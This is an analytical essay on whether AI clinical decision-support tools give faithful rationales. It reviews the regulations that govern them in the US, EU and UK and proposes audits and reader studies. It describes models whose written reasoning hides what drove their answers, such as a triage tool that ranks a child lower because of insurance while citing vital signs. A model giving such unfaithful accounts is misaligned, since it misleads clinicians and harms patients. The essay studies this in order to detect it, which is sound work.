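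Hospitals let doctors and nurses explain their decisions despite this weakness, but there are two reasons to demand more of software. First, nurses' hidden preferences differ, so a colleague on the next shift may lean the other way, while a model's preference is the same in every hospital that installs the same version. Second, a model is far easier to test. A developer can run the same notes through it as often as needed, changing only the patient's insurance, whereas a nurse can't forget a patient and assess him afresh.

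People may also be more cautious about a colleague's account than about text that looks like a log of a computation. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 recent papers that used chains of thought. Of the 42 on medical AI, 16 presented the technique as a way to make a model interpretable. This count is approximate because GPT-4o classified the claims, and its classifications matched a manual check on 83 of 100 papers. If researchers mistake a chain of thought for a reliable account of how a model reached its answer, busy clinicians probably do too.

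### When the origin of an argument matters

The most serious objection is that a good argument is good wherever it came from. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, it matters less whether an explanation is faithful than whether the person can use it to verify the answer. People often solve a problem by intuition and work out the justification later, which does no harm if the justification proves the answer.

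Barez and colleagues consider a medical version of this objection. A model might reach the right diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, then justify it with textbook knowledge that helps a doctor verify the diagnosis. They reply that such explanations can lead to excessive trust and hide systematic biases.

Which side is right depends on how far the stated facts settle the answer. If a tool quotes a guideline that rules out a drug, the doctor can check the passage, and it makes no difference to her patient whether the model used that passage or drew on a similar case. In the triage case, the facts support level 4 without ruling out level 3. The nurse is relying on the tool to weigh them, and insurance affected how it did so. Many clinical decisions also leave room for judgment, including whether to admit a patient or order another scan. In such cases, an unfaithful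 rationale can do harm that checking its facts won't prevent.

Choosing a level before seeing the tool's would have helped the nurse only if she had picked level 3 and kept to it.

Fok and Weld's argument also concerns one decision at a time, and they accept that faithful explanations may help people learn what a system can do. A nurse who reads hundreds of rationales about vital signs will come to believe that the tool judges vital signs well. If those rationales are unfaithful, she will then trust it in the wrong cases.

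### Faithful rationales can mislead too

Lack and colleagues point out that a faithful rationale for a wrong answer does not ensure that anyone will reject it, and the age-biased model in the University of Michigan trial illustrates this. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) likewise found that the effect of written explanations on people's willingness to follow advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice.

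Developers can also miss the problem if they measure faithfulness only by comparing outputs. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that an explanation can match all of a program's outputs and still conceal what the program uses. This can happen when one fact reliably predicts another. If all the insured children in a hospital's data had a family doctor and none of the uninsured children did, a rule based on having a family doctor would predict the tool's levels as well as one based on insurance. Having a family doctor would look like a medical consideration, since a child with a doctor can return for a check-up.

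Faithfulness alone therefore does not make a rationale safe, but it can still be useful. A nurse who read "level 4 because he has commercial insurance" would know at once that something was wrong.

### The experiment that is missing

No published trial appears to have varied whether a rationale was faithful while keeping the advice the same and the rationales equally plausible. Lakkaraju and Bastani came close, but their faithful explanation was also the less respectable one. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) varied how closely explanations matched a system. When the system was moderately accurate, only poorly matched explanations reduced trust, but people may have found those explanations less sensible. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) studied how people respond to flawed chains of thought, but an unfaithful rationale can be sound and still have played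 no part in the answer.

The experiment is awkward to design because two groups that see the same advice and rationale, word for word, will behave the same way on that case, whatever happened inside the tool. The rationales must therefore name different facts but be equally convincing.

Researchers could start with a simple triage formula, so that they know which measurement determines each output. For every case they would write two rationales, one naming the measurement that determined the triage level and the other naming a different, accurate measurement from the same chart. Clinicians outside the trial would rate the rationales, and the researchers would keep only pairs rated equally plausible and medically sound. In some cases the measurement behind the output would be a faulty reading, such as a pulse taken from a loose sensor, and the advice would be wrong as a result. Participants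 could ask for any measurement to be repeated.

Each clinician would first answer alone, then see the tool's advice with faithful rationales, unfaithful rationales, or none. If unfaithful rationales are a distinct danger, clinicians who see them should recheck the wrong measurement and accept wrong advice more often. The study could end with each clinician predicting how the tool would handle new patients, to test whether unfaithful rationales had misled them about how it works.

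Detecting a fall in resistance from 60% to 50% would take about 385 relevant decisions in each group, by the usual sample-size formula. If each clinician made six, each group would need about 65 clinicians, or nearly 100 with a moderate allowance for similarity among one person's decisions. Several of the trials described earlier recruited that many.

This design would not cover the insurance case, because no faithful rationale for that decision could be equally plausible. For that case, the useful comparison is between nurses who see only the level and nurses who also see the argument about vital signs. If the second group corrected fewer of the levels that insurance had changed, the rationale would be helping hide the fault.

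## What the law and regulators require now

None of the main rules in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires developers to prove that a tool's stated rationale reflects how it reached its recommendation, or that the rationale helps clinicians make better decisions. American law does give developers a strong reason to display a rationale, because software that lets clinicians review the basis for its recommendations can be exempt from regulation as a medical device. The table shows the rules as of early December 2026.

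| Rule | Does it require a display? | Does it require evidence about the display? |
|---|---|---|
| US exemption from device regulation | Yes, the basis for the recommendations | No, though the regulator may expect usability testing in some cases |
| US certification of health records (HTI-1), until 28 December 2026 | General facts about predictive tools, but no reasons for individual predictions | No |
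| EU AI Act, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Users must be able to interpret the output, but the Act sets no form | No specific test |
| UK medical-device regulations | No | Only as part of general evidence of safety and performance |
| Joint American, Canadian and British principles (voluntary) | Recommended where the tool's logic is available | No specific test |

### The American exemption

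In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took some decision-support software out of the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA explains the exemption in guidance dated 29 January 2026, which replaced a version it had issued on 6 January. Software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
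2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional, or gives her recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. Its purpose includes letting her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

Under the first condition, software that analyzes X-rays or photographs of skin is a device whether or not it displays a heat map. Showing reasoning can therefore qualify a tool for the exemption only if the tool works from records and text. Such a tool might show a rule, a feature list, cited sources or a written argument.

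The fourth condition concerns what the software is for, so a developer could meet it by giving clinicians a real opportunity to review the basis for its advice, even if most of them accepted the advice without looking.

### What developers have to disclose

The FDA recommends four kinds of disclosure to satisfy the fourth condition, though the guidance is not binding and developers may choose another way:

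- the tool's purpose, and the clinicians and patients it is meant for
- the patient data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be
- a plain-language account of how the developer built and validated the algorithm, including the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical studies
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including any data that are missing or unexpected

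The first three can go in the product's labelling, so a clinician may see only the last while treating a patient. The FDA also thinks it helps to show how the tool applied its logic to the patient, for instance by matching her data to a guideline's criteria. To avoid overloading clinicians, it advises putting the most useful information first and making further detail available.

Two examples in the guidance show that disclosure can determine whether the FDA considers a tool a device. Both tools rank approved drugs for a patient by analysing a database of clinical studies. The first, for cancer, gives clinicians the full study reports, a summary of each study's strength and the basis for the ranking. It also identifies the studies that best match the patient. The FDA does not consider it a device. The FDA considers the second tool, for depression, a device because it doesn't provide the full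 reports or identify the best-matching studies and other considerations, such as drug warnings.

By the same reasoning, the developer of the depression tool could take it out of device regulation by adding the missing information, without changing any recommendations or showing that doctors then chose better drugs. In the antidepressant experiment described earlier, explanations did not protect clinicians from bad recommendations.

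A company that decides its software meets the four conditions can sell it without premarket review by the FDA. The FDA may later disagree, but nobody has to test the display before the software is sold. The guidance mentions only that developers "may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. Such a test might show that clinicians can find and understand the basis for a recommendation without showing that this helps them reject wrong advice.

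Faithfulness gets even less attention. The FDA treats one tool, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, as a device partly because it does not show clinicians which variables influenced its recommendations. Read literally, this calls for a faithful account, since listing variables that had no influence would not be enough. But the FDA recommends no way to check whether an account is faithful.

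The exemption makes sense for advice a doctor can easily check, such as the drug-interaction warnings that the FDA lists among the software it does not regulate as devices. It makes less sense for predictions, which a doctor usually can't check even if she knows every input.

### Single recommendations and urgent decisions

The third condition covers recommendations but not what the FDA calls a "specific preventive, diagnostic, or treatment output or directive". In 2022 the FDA took this to mean that software had to offer more than one option, according to *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, an analysis by the law firm Cooley. The FDA now says it will not enforce device requirements against a tool that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. Such a tool is still legally a device, so developers depend on the FDA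 continuing this policy.

In one of the FDA's examples, software recommends a particular antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. In another, it assigns patients with chronic back pain either to conservative treatment or to a spine surgeon. The change means developers don't have to add unsuitable options just to make a list. But they have to judge when only one option is appropriate, and the guidance gives examples without a method for deciding.

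Lists were not clearly safer anyway, since radiologists in Spitzer's experiment usually accepted the top diagnosis on a list even when it was wrong.

The FDA is stricter about urgent decisions. It considers clinicians unlikely to have time to review the basis for an urgent recommendation, so no display can satisfy the fourth condition. A tool that estimates the long-term risk of a heart attack or stroke may qualify for the lenient policy, but one that predicts an event in the next 24 hours does not. Software that detects sepsis and raises an alarm is also a device, so tools like TREWS and COMPOSER would be regulated.

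The FDA's reason is automation bias, which it believes increases when people must act quickly. Cooley objects that physicians make urgent decisions throughout their work, and that the FDA cites only one article, published by an aerospace institute in 2004, to support its concern. The criticism of the citation is fair, although newer experiments with radiologists and prescribers have found substantial automation bias. Those experiments did not test the FDA's narrower claim that urgency makes the bias worse.

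The FDA's reasoning also implies that clinicians with enough time can catch errors by reviewing the basis for a recommendation. The CORA study gives some reason to doubt this, because its physicians often abandoned correct answers even though they had to read the sources first.

### What remains unclear about generative AI

The main text of the guidance mentions AI and machine learning as methods a developer might disclose, but it does not discuss generative AI. Developers therefore have to work out how rules written for fixed inputs and algorithms apply to a language model.

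The hardest question is whether an argument written by the model counts as the basis for its recommendation. In Afolabi's hint tests, models often left out what had changed their answers. A developer could say that such an argument still lets a doctor judge the recommendation on its merits, but the triage example shows that this is true only when the stated facts are enough to show whether the recommendation is right.

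The FDA also intends to keep regulating software that bases a specific diagnosis on information that isn't traceable to well-understood and accepted sources. A tool that retrieves clinical guidelines seems to use such sources, but its model was also trained on a vast amount of other text. The guidance does not specify whether retrieving the guidelines is enough to meet the sourcing standard.

General-purpose assistants are also hard to describe in the way the FDA recommends. A tool that answers questions on any disease has no single patient population, and a validation study on one kind of question may be weak evidence of how well the tool answers others.

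### HTI-1 and its repeal

The American government's Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) runs a certification programme for electronic health records. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified software, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

ONC published its HTI-1 rule in January 2024. It applies to predictive tools that developers supply as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program and Information Blocking* (2026) explains. Since January 2025, developers have had to make 31 facts about each such tool, called source attributes, available to users. The critical essay Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises what they cover:

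- who built the tool and who paid for it
- its intended use and patients, and its known risks and limits
- the data it learned from
- how the developer validated it and how well it performs
- plans for maintaining and monitoring it

Users could see the information on the screen, by clicking for more detail, or through a link, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The attributes also state whether the tool uses demographic data or social circumstances such as housing, which could alert a hospital to an influence that a rationale leaves out. But the attributes describe the tool in general, so they can't show a doctor what affected the prediction for her patient.

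A later rule, HTI-5, abolishes these requirements. ONC first proposed removing 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revising seven. The final rule removes only 14 and revises seven, but it still drops the disclosures for predictive tools and the developers' duty to manage the tools' risks (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. Most of it takes effect on 28 December, and a few provisions follow on 1 January 2027, according to GAO's review for Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*. The old requirements therefore remain in force for about three more weeks.

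### The argument over removing the disclosures

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC's reasons for the change are that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care, that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal anti-discrimination rules. In its proposal, ONC also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*.

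The government estimates that HTI-5 will save about $108 million a year in perpetuity, which has a present value of $1.55 billion. This estimate covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the AI disclosures cost. The EHR Association (2026), which represents makers of health-record software, welcomed several of the changes to certification but did not mention the AI disclosures in its statement.

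Critics reply that the main readers were always hospitals' governance, purchasing and safety teams, not busy clinicians. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some made this argument. These teams could use the disclosures to decide whether to buy a tool, and later to check whether it performs as the developer promised. Even if clinicians open a page too seldom to justify showing it to them, that is a poor reason to stop giving hospitals the information.

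ONC's appeal to the FDA is also weak for the many tools that aren't regulated as devices. Nonalgorithmic concludes that only the anti-discrimination rule now sets a federal minimum for these tools. That slightly overstates the gap, because the FDA still recommends that developers of exempt tools disclose the tools' data and validation results. But its recommendations aren't binding, and they don't cover disclosure of who paid for a tool or how the developer will monitor it.

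The anti-discrimination rule requires hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by decision-support tools on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability. Insurance is not a listed ground. This rule, too, might therefore not cover a triage tool that moved insured children down the queue, like the one in the earlier example, unless insurance was a proxy for a protected ground.

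### The European Union

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, but its main duties for clinical tools do not apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that amendments postponing them took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems in products that EU safety law already regulates.

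Most clinical decision support will probably come under the later date. European medical-device law covers software with a medical purpose, and an independent body must usually assess software that informs diagnosis or treatment before it is sold. The AI Act treats AI products that need such an assessment as high-risk. Letting clinicians review the basis for a recommendation does not exempt a product in Europe, so developers there lack the incentive to do so that American law creates.

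The boundary between the two laws may still change. According to a European Parliament summary, the 2026 amendments narrow the definition of a "safety component", which is one way a system can be classed as high-risk. This should matter less for software that is a medical device in its own right. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed moving medical devices to another part of the Act, so that most high-risk duties would apply to them only through later medical-device rules.

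The Act's transparency duty requires developers to make a high-risk system clear enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy and known risks and, "where applicable", describe any ability to provide information that explains its output. A developer could probably comply with good instructions and a well-labelled risk score, without giving a reason for each prediction.

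Under the Act's human oversight duty, developers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, and disregard or override it. They must also enable those people to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly. Hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Awareness alone may not help much, since flawed advice misled even the AI-trained physicians in Qazi's trial. The Act does not require developers to measure how often users resist wrong advice, with or without a rationale. Medical-device law requires clinical evidence and steps to reduce user error, so an assessor could ask for a study of the display. However, the law does not require a comparison of advice with reasons and advice alone.

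The AI Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers only the stand-alone uses listed in the Act, so it does not apply to most diagnostic and treatment tools. The list does include systems that triage emergency patients and systems that sort emergency calls.

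The parents of the boy whose insurance affected his triage level could therefore ask a European hospital for an explanation, if the decision met the other conditions. But the hospital might know only what the tool displayed, and tell them in good faith that his vital signs were normal. Its explanation would then repeat the tool's unfaithful rationale. The right to an explanation also depends on the Act's high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

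### The United Kingdom and the joint principles

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates decision-support software under medical-device regulations from 2002. The regulations require manufacturers to show that a device is safe and performs as intended, but do not specifically require the device to display a rationale.

Under the MHRA's guidance, whether software is a device also depends partly on what the clinician reviews, though the test differs from the American one. Software that only provides information for a professional to judge may not be a device, but software that calculates or interprets something may be one if the professional does not review the raw data. A persuasive written argument would not obviously help a developer show that its software is not a device, because the test is whether the clinician looks at the patient's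 own data.

The MHRA's 2022 plan to reform medical software regulation included a project, Glass Box, on how well people can interpret AI and how that affects safety. In September 2025 the agency announced a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

In June 2024, the MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada jointly published transparency principles for medical devices that use machine learning. The principles define transparency as clearly communicating appropriate information about a device, including its intended use, development, performance and, when available, its logic. Transparency therefore includes explainability, the degree to which that logic can be explained in terms people understand. The regulators recommend involving users in the design and choosing what to show, and when, to suit each audience and stage of work.

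These principles build on a set that the three regulators issued in 2021, which advised developers to focus on how well the clinician and the AI perform together instead of on the model alone. That advice comes closest to requiring the right kind of evidence, since a rationale can matter only by affecting their joint performance. But the advice is voluntary, and a developer could follow it by testing clinicians with the complete tool, which would not show whether the rationale had helped.

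## What hospitals and regulators should require before a rationale is shown

Hospitals can't assume that a rationale will help. Jackson and colleagues found 13 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' performance with a tool. Performance improved in five, did not change in six and got worse in two. In three of the 13, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice, even though overall performance improved in two of those three.

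Four tests could show how a particular rationale affects decisions before every clinician in a hospital sees it.

| Test | What it measures | Who could run it | Result that should stop the display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the rationale | Whether it reports what drove the answer, and whether cited passages prove the answer | Developer, with an outside check | It often omits a detail that changed the answer, or cites passages that do not prove the answer |
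| Reader study with planted errors | Adoption of correct advice and resistance to wrong advice, with and without the rationale | Developer or a group of hospitals | Resistance may have fallen by more than a limit set in advance |
| Silent trial | Accuracy on local patients, and how often the tool and clinicians disagree | Hospital | The tool is clearly less accurate than the developer reported, or the expected net gain from the rationale is negative |
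| Staged release with a randomized display | Overrides, reading time, harmful reversals and differences between patient groups | Hospital, or several together | Harmful reversals exceed the limit, or one patient group fares clearly worse |

Researchers and standards bodies already use or recommend parts of these tests, but none of the guidance discussed below combines them or specifies which results should stop a rationale from being shown. The order and the stopping rules are inferences from the evidence in earlier sections, and a hospital could reasonably choose stricter or looser rules.

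If the tool passes its tests but the rationale fails, the hospital can remove the rationale and keep the tool. In the United States, however, software that does not show the basis for its recommendations may lose its exemption from device regulation. A developer could probably keep the exemption by showing the relevant guideline, the patient's data and the validation results, without an argument written by the model. Tests of exempt tools should therefore compare the full rationale with the minimum information needed to keep the exemption.

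### Auditing the rationale and its sources

The audit comes first because software can run most of it. The auditor adds details to each case that should not affect the tool's answer, such as the patient's insurance or a colleague's mistaken guess, and checks whether the rationale mentions the ones that change it. The cases should resemble the tool's intended use more closely than exam questions do. The auditor should also rerun each unaltered case to see how often the answer changes even when the case does not.

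One workable rule would be to withhold a tool's rationales if they omit the planted detail in more than a tenth of the cases where that detail clearly changed the answer. The threshold is arbitrary, but the three commercial models that Afolabi and colleagues tested would have failed by a wide margin, since even the best disclosed a wrong hint only about half the time. If the omitted detail is the patient's insurance, the developer must also correct the advice, because hiding the rationale would not shorten the wait for the child in the earlier triage example.

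*LExT* (2025), a framework for scoring language models' explanations, combines plausibility and faithfulness into one measure of trustworthiness. Hospitals should ask for the two scores separately, because explanations that are convincing but unfaithful are the most likely to mislead.

Cited sources need a different check. An auditor has to ask whether each passage proves the answer, and count how many wrong answers come with a citation that looks supportive. *Testing and Evaluation Framework*, from the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, companies and patient groups, suggests benchmarks for language models that answer clinical questions from retrieved documents. These include 100% verifiable citations, at least 90% agreement with specialty guidelines, and invented content in under 5% of outputs with references. CORA, the skin-disease system, would probably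 have met the first benchmark, because its citations came from real guidelines and a textbook. But when three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions, they judged that only 60.6% of the cited passages supported CORA's answer.

The audit should also include questions that the tool's library cannot answer. CORA's search found evidence that the software rated sufficient for only 45.5% of 4,855 questions, and Chanda and colleagues chose the questions for their physicians from that group. Doctors in a clinic would also ask questions outside that group. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that warn when a search found little, or that distinguish sources that prove the answer from sources that only cover the same subject.

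### A reader study with planted errors

The reader study tests how clinicians respond to a rationale, which an audit can't show. Each clinician answers a case alone, sees the tool's advice either with or without its rationale, and answers again. Chanda and colleagues recommend reporting results separately for cases where the clinician and the tool disagree, especially those where the tool is wrong. This would be a change from usual practice. They cite a review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as the main measure.

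Suppose clinicians keep 80% of their right answers when they see wrong advice alone, and a hospital wants to know whether the rationale lowers this to 65%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs this many relevant decisions:

**n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.35) ÷ (0.80 − 0.65)² ≈ 136**

A decision is relevant only if the clinician was right at first and the tool was wrong. That was true of 48 of the 736 decisions in the CORA study, or 6.5%. At that rate, each group would have to make about 2,100 decisions to produce 136 relevant ones.

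Researchers can reduce this number considerably by deliberately giving wrong advice in more cases. The table compares a study that relies on natural errors, as the CORA study did, with one that gives each clinician 24 cases and wrong advice in eight of them. It assumes clinicians are initially right in half of those eight cases, which is close to the CORA figure.

| | Natural errors | Planted errors |
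|---|---|---|
| Cases per clinician | 16 | 24 |
| Relevant decisions per clinician | About 1 | About 4 |
| Clinicians needed per group | 131 | 34 |
| Clinicians needed per group, allowing for clustering | 131 | 45 |

Clustering means that one clinician's decisions tend to resemble each other, so researchers learn less from four decisions by one clinician than from four by different clinicians. If a tenth of the variation in resistance comes from differences between clinicians, as assumed in the last row, the required number of decisions rises by 30% when each clinician makes four. Natural errors need almost no allowance for clustering because each clinician makes only about one relevant decision.

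The study with planted errors would need 90 clinicians in total. Chanda and colleagues expected 16 questions to take 20 to 30 minutes, so 24 similar questions should take each clinician up to 45 minutes, or less than 70 hours for all 90. Reviewing full patient records would take longer. Detecting a smaller effect would also take far more time, since a fall from 80% to 75% would require about 1,100 relevant decisions in each group.

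The best errors to plant are ones the tool actually made, shown with the rationales it gave. Invented errors may be more or less convincing than the tool's own. Finding enough real ones should not be hard. CORA correctly answered 86.4% of the 1,958 questions eligible for the reader study, which left about 270 wrong answers to choose from.

Participants should not know beforehand how much of the advice is wrong, and researchers should tell them afterwards. The invitations to the CORA study did not mention that some answers were incorrect. Clinicians may still grow suspicious when a third of the advice is wrong, so they might resist wrong advice less in practice than in the study. But both groups see the same errors, so the difference between the groups should be more reliable than either group's result.

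Before the study starts, the hospital should choose the largest fall in resistance it would accept, and it should show the rationale only if the 95% confidence interval rules out a larger one. Finding no significant fall is not enough, because with 136 relevant decisions in each group and 80% resistance in both, the interval would include a fall of more than nine points.

The net-gain formula can help set that limit. In the earlier example, where the clinician was right and the tool wrong in 80 of every 1,000 decisions, a 15-point fall in resistance would cause 12 more harmful reversals. The rationale would have to raise adoption by about seven points to offset them, or by 13 if the hospital considered a reversal twice as serious as an uncorrected mistake. The same 90 clinicians would provide roughly 190 decisions per group for measuring adoption.

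### A silent trial on local patients

A silent trial can show how often clinicians and the tool will disagree in practice, which a reader study can't do because its researchers chose how often the tool was wrong. In a silent trial, the hospital runs the tool on current patients without showing anyone its output, then compares that output with what clinicians decided and what proved to be right. If nobody learns the right answer, for instance because the patient recovered at home, an expert panel has to judge a sample of these cases.

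Local figures can reverse the decision about whether to show a rationale. Suppose that in the reader study the rationale raised adoption by ten points and lowered resistance by ten. In the silent trial at a general clinic, only the tool was right in 150 of every 1,000 decisions, and only the clinician in 60. Showing the rationale there should lead to nine more right decisions per 1,000 (15 gained and 6 lost). At a specialist centre where the figures are 50 and 90, it should lead to four fewer (5 gained and 9 lost).

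The silent trial also tests the tool itself. The guide *Evaluation and Monitoring* recommends checking a tool on the hospital's own past records first, because a model that works at an academic centre may do worse at a hospital with different patients. CHAI suggests aiming to keep differences in accuracy or calibration between sites or patient groups within 5–10%, and investigating larger ones. A hospital could reasonably keep the tool switched off until it has explained such a gap. Staff should also read some of the rationales, since a tool that performed well on tidy test cases may cite an outdated blood result from a real chart.

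### Randomizing the display during release

If the earlier results are good enough, the hospital can release the tool to a limited number of clinicians and randomly assign half of them to see the rationale. Randomizing clinicians is better than randomizing patients, because a doctor who has read many rationales may judge the tool differently even in cases that don't show one.

Computer logs can record overrides and the time each clinician spends on the page. Neither shows whether a decision was right, so a panel that doesn't know which display the clinician saw should review a sample of both overridden and accepted advice. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of cancer treatment, also recommends keeping records of how clinicians review, override or act on advice, and starting those records before researchers have established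 the model's accuracy.

Harmful reversals are harder to find, since clinicians rarely record an opinion before reading the tool's advice. The hospital could ask them to record one first in a small random sample of cases. CHAI recommends counting how often clinicians override advice for safety reasons. This count is useful, but it includes only errors that clinicians noticed, so it misses harmful reversals, in which the clinician accepted the error.

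Detecting differences between patient groups requires much more data. Suppose the rationale lowers resistance by 15 points for half of patients and has no effect for the other half. Detecting that difference would take about four times as many relevant decisions as detecting a 15-point fall for everyone, so several hospitals would probably have to combine their results. Auditors can more easily test whether the tool treats similar patients differently by changing one detail in the same record.

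An independent panel should examine the results at fixed intervals and have the power to switch off the rationale. It should also check directly for harm to patients, because an alert can succeed in stopping orders and still delay necessary treatment, as the warfarin alert did.

### What existing guidance covers

The main American guidance for hospitals is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, published in 2025 by CHAI and the Joint Commission, an independent non-profit that accredits hospitals. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, how they looked for bias, and whether they will validate it on a sample that represents local patients. After installation, it advises hospitals to check tools that inform clinical decisions more often than administrative ones, and to report safety problems confidentially to an outside organisation. The guidance mentions the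 "black box" problem as a risk but includes no test of the reasons a tool displays.

CHAI (2026) followed this in May with playbooks on eight subjects, including risk assessment, vendor management and staff training. The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, it assesses how a hospital governs AI and does not certify individual tools. A hospital could therefore earn it while displaying untested rationales. Hackensack Meridian Health's *HMH Becomes First Health System to Earn Responsible Use of AI* (2026) announced the first award to a health network in July.

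CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a set of slides for community clinics, recommends steps including a silent evaluation followed by a small pilot. The slides do not mention randomizing what clinicians see.

Two other documents are standards for reporting research. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) introduces DECIDE-AI, which covers small studies of a tool in live use before a large trial. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) introduces CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard checklist for randomized trials.

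| Test | Guidance for hospitals | CHAI's testing framework | DECIDE-AI | CONSORT-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness audit | No | No | No | No |
| Citation check | No | Yes, with benchmarks | No | No |
| Reader study with and without the rationale | No | No | No | No |
| Silent trial | Yes | Partly, by comparing accuracy between sites | No | No |
| Staged release with a randomized display | Pilot and monitoring only | Tracks task time, safety overrides and patient groups | How to report a small live study | How to report a randomized trial |

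*New Reporting Guidelines for Healthcare AIs Released* reports that the DECIDE-AI experts considered an item on whether people can interpret a tool's output, but left it out because the tool's clinical value may not depend on this. They also left out trust, for which they found no commonly accepted measure. Both decisions are reasonable if the aim is to judge a tool by its results. But when a tool displays reasons, those reasons contribute to the results, and readers need to know whether the reasons helped.

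CONSORT-AI comes closer, because it requires researchers to state which version of the algorithm they used, describe its output and explain how that output contributed to decisions. They must also report any analysis of the tool's errors or justify not doing one. Its glossary counts a heat map as a form of output. But a trial could satisfy all 14 items without comparing advice that has a heat map with advice that doesn't.

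CHAI's testing framework includes a review by clinicians, who score a tool's answers for correctness and possible harm, and a stress test that uses confusing or misleading questions. Both measure the quality of the answers, but not what a clinician does with a bad one. CHAI describes the displayed references as a way for users to verify answers effectively, but physicians in the CORA study often failed to do this when the answer was wrong.

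### Dividing the work

Developers are best placed to organise the audit and the reader study, because they can run the tool thousands of times and one study can serve many customers. But they have an interest in planting errors that clinicians will easily spot, so someone else should choose the cases and check the analysis. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) describes a general framework for such checks, with assessors independent of the people who design, develop and deploy the system.

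Regulators should decide which tools need a reader study and make the results public. For tools they regulate as medical devices, they could ask for the study as part of the evidence of safety and performance. The FDA can't require a reader study for exempt software, but its guidance could recommend planted-error studies where it now says only that developers may need usability testing.

Hospitals have to run the silent trial and the staged release, because only they have the patients and staff. They can also require the first two tests by contract for tools that no regulator reviews. The contract should give the hospital permission to test the tool, advance notice of updates and a switch that turns the rationale off. CHAI's framework divides the work similarly. Under it, developers and hospitals both check citations, and only hospitals measure task time.

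### Cost, updates, access and delay

Small hospitals can't do all of this alone. CHAI's slides describe community clinics with limited IT and data infrastructure, small or overstretched compliance teams and little bargaining power with vendors, and suggest that they share services. Hospitals need not repeat a reader study at every site if its participants resemble the clinicians who will use the tool. A rural clinic staffed mainly by nurse practitioners should not rely on a study of academic radiologists, but it could rely on one that several similar clinics ran together. *Clinical CDS Citation Accuracy Evaluation* (Kejriwal, 2025) provides free code for CHAI that checks whether a tool's citations are valid and verifiable, though a person still has to judge whether they prove the answer.

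Many simple rationales need fewer tests. A drug alert that names the two interacting drugs shows the rule that triggered it, so a faithfulness audit would add nothing.

Updates are a more serious problem because an updated model may give different answers with more persuasive rationales. In ConsultantLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*, Girish Nadkarni of Mount Sinai recommends reassessing language models regularly for this reason. Chanda and colleagues used a model that a hospital can run on its own computers, partly to keep the version fixed, which they say services available only over the internet don't allow. CONSORT-AI doesn't cover systems that keep learning from new data.

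A sensible compromise would be to repeat the automated audit after every update, but repeat the reader study only if the audit results, the tool's typical errors or the form of the rationale change substantially. Findings about a rationale's format may still hold after the model is replaced, but nobody has established for how long. The Joint Commission and CHAI already advise hospitals to have vendors tell them about changes that might call for an extra check.

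Some vendors will refuse access, but they can't easily prevent a hospital from planting hints or changing a patient's details, since these tests only require entering cases and reading the results. The hospital does need the vendor's help to edit the model's hidden reasoning, or to randomize the display if the product has no switch for it. CHAI recommends contracts that include a right to audit and a way to leave. A single clinic may not get such terms, but hospitals that buy together have a better chance. If the vendor still refuses, the hospital should treat the rationale as untested and look for a product that lets it turn the rationale off.

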